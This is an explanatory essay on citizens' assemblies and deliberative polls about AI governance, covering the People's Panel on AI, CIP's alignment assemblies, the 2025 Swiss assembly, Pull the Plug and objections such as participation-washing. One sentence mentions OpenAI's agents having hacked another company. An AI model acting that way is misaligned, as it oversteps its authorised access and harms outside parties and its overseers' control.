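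In a deliberative poll, a related method, participants also read briefing materials and talk in groups. They answer the same questions before and after instead of writing recommendations, and researchers compare them with a control group that did not take part.

### The People's Panel on AI

In November 2023, the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Connected by Data, a nonprofit that wants communities to have more say over data and AI, ran the People's Panel on AI alongside it. The Sortition Foundation, which organizes lotteries for assemblies, advertised the panel to people already on its contact list. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (Davies, 2023) reports that over 490 were interested and that the foundation drew 12, balanced by sex, age, ethnicity, region and experience of AI. The 11 who took part included carers, civil servants,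 retired engineers and the owner of a tearoom, but 11 people drawn from a list of volunteers can't represent a country.

The panel spent four days in London. Members tried out AI tools, watched recordings from the summit and attended the AI Fringe, a series of public events whose stated aim was to widen the discussion beyond the summit's focus on advanced models. They also questioned a government official and three specialists in technology policy, responsible AI and the future of work. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) names all four, none of whom came from an organization that works mainly on catastrophic risk.

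*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists all seven recommendations that the panel presented on its last day. Members wanted a global governing body that includes citizens, a system of British governance with citizens at its center, and education about AI in schools, homes and workplaces. They also asked for a "safe transition" at work, with training that employers might help to fund. They wanted AI models to have something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which companies would share when things went wrong. Finally, they called for a continuing national conversation and a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.

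The panel's eleven members also reviewed the summit. They were glad that governments had acknowledged the importance of AI safety, but thought the summit had said too little about both present harms and catastrophe. They wanted to hear more about climate change, social media and the power of technologists, and about "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction".

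The organizers, Tennison and Davies, report in *Let's give people power over AI* that members arrived mostly afraid of AI and left more hopeful. They attribute this to hands-on experience of what the tools could not do. In 2023, for example, members found that ChatGPT couldn't tell them the day's weather. That kind of reassurance goes out of date quickly, and a panel that met after OpenAI's agents hacked another company might not have left more hopeful.

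The panel had little visible effect on policy. Two members spoke at an industry conference that December, and others joined events on education and public participation. In March 2024, Connected by Data (2024) still listed getting policymakers to take the recommendations seriously as a challenge. The organizers looked for sponsors to keep the panel going. Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* reports that they later ran a six-person advisory panel for a research program, but recruited people with experience of public engagement instead of choosing members by lottery.

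### Alignment assemblies

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organization, runs what it calls alignment assemblies, which take public input directly to the companies that build AI. In 2023, it worked with OpenAI to survey about a thousand Americans, chosen to be representative. According to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, said the main finding was that people wanted OpenAI to be more accountable to its users.

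The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes its project with Anthropic, in which about a thousand Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot to follow, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that this model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of the model trained on principles from Anthropic's staff. This is unusually direct evidence of public input changing a product.

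But participants contributed online without meeting, so the project was closer to an open-ended survey than to an assembly. They also answered a question about how an AI system should behave, which assumes that a company will build one. A participant who thought Anthropic should stop training larger models had no way to make that the outcome.

### The assemblies of 2025 and 2026

The Swiss assembly of November 2025 published the most complete account of its methods and results, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026). The center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 people, about 2.5% of those invited, volunteered for the four days, and organizers drew 40 of them by weighted lottery. Volunteers were more likely to have a university education.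 The weighting corrected for this, but it could not make up for the absence of people who never replied.

Members spent the first weekend learning about AI and sorting their concerns into eight groups. On the second weekend, they reduced the groups to five, set objectives and drafted 20 proposals, watching on a large screen as an editor changed the text. Few of the campaigners' supporters have been able to write the demand themselves, as these members did.

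None of the 20 proposals mentions superintelligence or a pause, even though the questionnaire had shown plenty of concern about control. Among the 734 respondents, 63% were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% who worried about job losses. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI drew 21% of the answers about priorities for Swiss policy, while protecting workers drew 9%. Yet the assembly devoted one of its five issues to work and none to control. It came closest to addressing control in a general message at the front of its report, which describes AI as a "good servant, bad master" and calls for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own.

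The choice of speakers may explain some of this. The main expert covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs and Swiss projects, and two politicians discussed regulation, data security and digital sovereignty. The published program does not mention loss of control. Members may also have concluded that Swiss politicians could do more about retraining than about research in California. By the end, they viewed AI more favorably on average, a statistically significant change.

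Other deliberations had narrower subjects. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to consider Colorado's law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). The control groups had 273 and 67 people, respectively. In May 2026, Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, opened a statewide deliberation on AI and work (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). Volunteers first answered a questionnaire, and their answers would help set the topics for small-group discussions (California Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you on AI*).

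The closest thing to an assembly on catastrophic risk was a five-week inquiry that Project Save the World, a group concerned with global threats, held for its own members from October 2025 (Peace Magazine, *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The participants had volunteered, so their views are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. They recommended, among other things, a global assembly on AI with members chosen by lottery.

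People can also become more worried after hearing the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience that heard a talk on existential risk and a two-sided conversation about it. The median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if developed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least beforehand changed their estimates most. The audience had chosen to attend, and its initial median was far above the 1% and 15% medians that pollsters found in 2023. The Swiss organizers asked about AI in general, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, they suggest that the program matters a lot, and that nobody can predict from the existing assemblies what 40 Swiss residents would propose after four days on superintelligence.

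### What participants asked for, and what the field did with it

The table sets the two best-documented assemblies beside the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement.

| | People's Panel, 2023 | Swiss assembly, 2025 | FLI's statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping AI | No request | No halt, but limits on AI systems' power to decide alone | Prohibition on superintelligence |
| Institutions | A global body that includes citizens | A federal AI office and an independent auditor | None |
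| Jobs | Training, perhaps with employers' money | A levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses; help with changing careers | None |
| Education | In schools, homes and workplaces | For all ages, with help for people dependent on AI | None |
| When AI causes harm | Flight recorders for models | A task force on cybercrime | None |
| The public's role | A continuing panel and a say in British decisions | Citizens help to assess national strategy | A veto on lifting the prohibition |

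FLI meant its statement to cover one subject, so its omissions are not failures. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 covers much more of what the assemblies wanted, but it has nothing as concrete as their proposals about training and who should pay for it.

No catastrophic-risk organization appears to have changed a demand because of an assembly. The disclosed funders of the People's Panel (the Mozilla Foundation, two university programs and the Ada Lovelace Institute) and of the Swiss assembly (EPFL and the Mercator foundation) are not among the catastrophic-risk field's main donors. CIP had a closer connection to the field. Its founders, Siddarth, Huang and Wang, announced its launch on an effective altruism forum and invited readers to collaborate, though this is not evidence of funding. In 2026, Connected by Data and others started the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to give public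 deliberation a formal place in global AI governance. FLI, MIRI, CAIS, ControlAI and PauseAI are not among its listed supporters.

These groups have a practical reason to be interested in assemblies. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) concludes that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization. An assembly would show campaigners which concerns people raise for themselves. But if campaigners used the results only to write better advertisements for the same prohibition, they would be treating the assembly as a focus group.

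### Pull the Plug

Pull the Plug, which marched with PauseAI UK in February 2026, is the British group that has made citizens' assemblies its main demand. It describes itself as a nonviolent grassroots movement that wants to end "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI" and is not against technology. It calls on the government to fund assemblies on AI and implement whatever they decide. It says that if ministers would rather listen to industry lobbyists, it will "set up a Citizens' Assembly on AI" itself. It raises money from members, foundations and individual donors.

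This demand differs from PauseAI's because it leaves the content of the rules to other people. The coalition behind the February march asked for both binding assemblies and a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). If an assembly heard the evidence and voted against a pause, the coalition would have to give up one of its demands.

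An assembly organized by Pull the Plug would also lack the power the group most wants, since only the government could carry out the assembly's decisions. Technology companies would object that a group marching against them had picked the experts. Pull the Plug could reduce that problem by letting an opponent help, as the AI Policy Institute did when it wrote poll questions with Dean Ball.

The wider public has shown little interest in the idea. A 2025 petition asked the British government to hold an assembly on AI and enact all its recommendations, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years. It closed with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*.

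### Objections and replies

Organizers still choose the question and the experts. In Switzerland, EPFL's AI center hosted the assembly, helped pay for it and supplied the main speaker. Members then proposed lasting public funding for AI research at EPFL and other universities. Nothing suggests that anyone pressured them, and they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people who have heard only one program can't easily tell what it left out. Organizers can reply that members set the five issues themselves, which a petition or poll wouldn't give them as much freedom to do, and that anyone can inspect the published program.

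Governments can ignore an assembly's recommendations, as the British government largely seems to have done with the People's Panel. Pull the Plug wants to make those recommendations binding. That alarms people who remember how often the public has been wrong about vaccines or nuclear power, but assembly members hear evidence first, so polls on vaccines are a poor guide to what they would decide. Accountability is a harder problem, because voters can remove an MP who makes a bad decision but not an assembly member. A middle course is to require officials to respond. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, the white paper behind the Citizens' Track proposes that governing bodies create "docking points", fixed places in their procedures where they must consider the conclusions of public deliberations.

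Assemblies are also expensive and can be slow. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report* puts the cost of an in-person deliberative poll at $1 million to $2 million and of a global assembly at over $10 million. Those are large sums for PauseAI but not for the field. FLI's 2026 advertising campaign had a budget of up to $8 million, enough for at least four in-person polls. Connected by Data, however, organized the People's Panel in six weeks and thought its members had informed opinions after about six hours of discussion.

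Some decisions must be made too quickly for an assembly. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that citizens should not try to diagnose a technical incident, because that requires specialists and may involve dangerous information. It argues that citizens are well placed to decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency, and to judge afterwards whether officials kept to those limits. For example, an assembly could have debated when a minister may shut down a data center, a power that ControlAI and a few MPs tried to write into law. Leaving technical diagnosis to specialists also answers much of the objection that citizens lack expertise.

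The last objection is that an organization can ask people for their views, take credit for listening and keep every decision for itself, which Mona Sloane and her co-authors call "participation-washing." The companies' record partly supports this objection. Hélène Landemore, who advised OpenAI on a 2023 program that paid ten teams to test ways of gathering public input, writes that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. In January 2026, Anthropic published new principles for its Claude models. A small internal team wrote them with help from a few outside experts and the model itself, although Anthropic's earlier experiment with the public had gone well.

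Landemore nevertheless wants AI companies to run the first stage of a global consultation, because their chatbots already reach about a billion people each. Slower online deliberations and national assemblies would then correct the results. She admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy and that AI models would distort what people told them. Her plan would also let the companies that most need supervision collect and summarize the public's views on how to supervise them, which Sloane warns against.

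By September 2026, Landemore had a proposal that depended less on the companies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay with Audrey Tang, argues that rival companies and countries might slow down if each could trust the others to do the same. Independent evaluators could check their systems, and a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, would help decide the pace. If FLI used such an assembly to test for the "strong public buy-in" in its superintelligence statement, and promised in advance to accept either answer, the participants could change FLI's demand.
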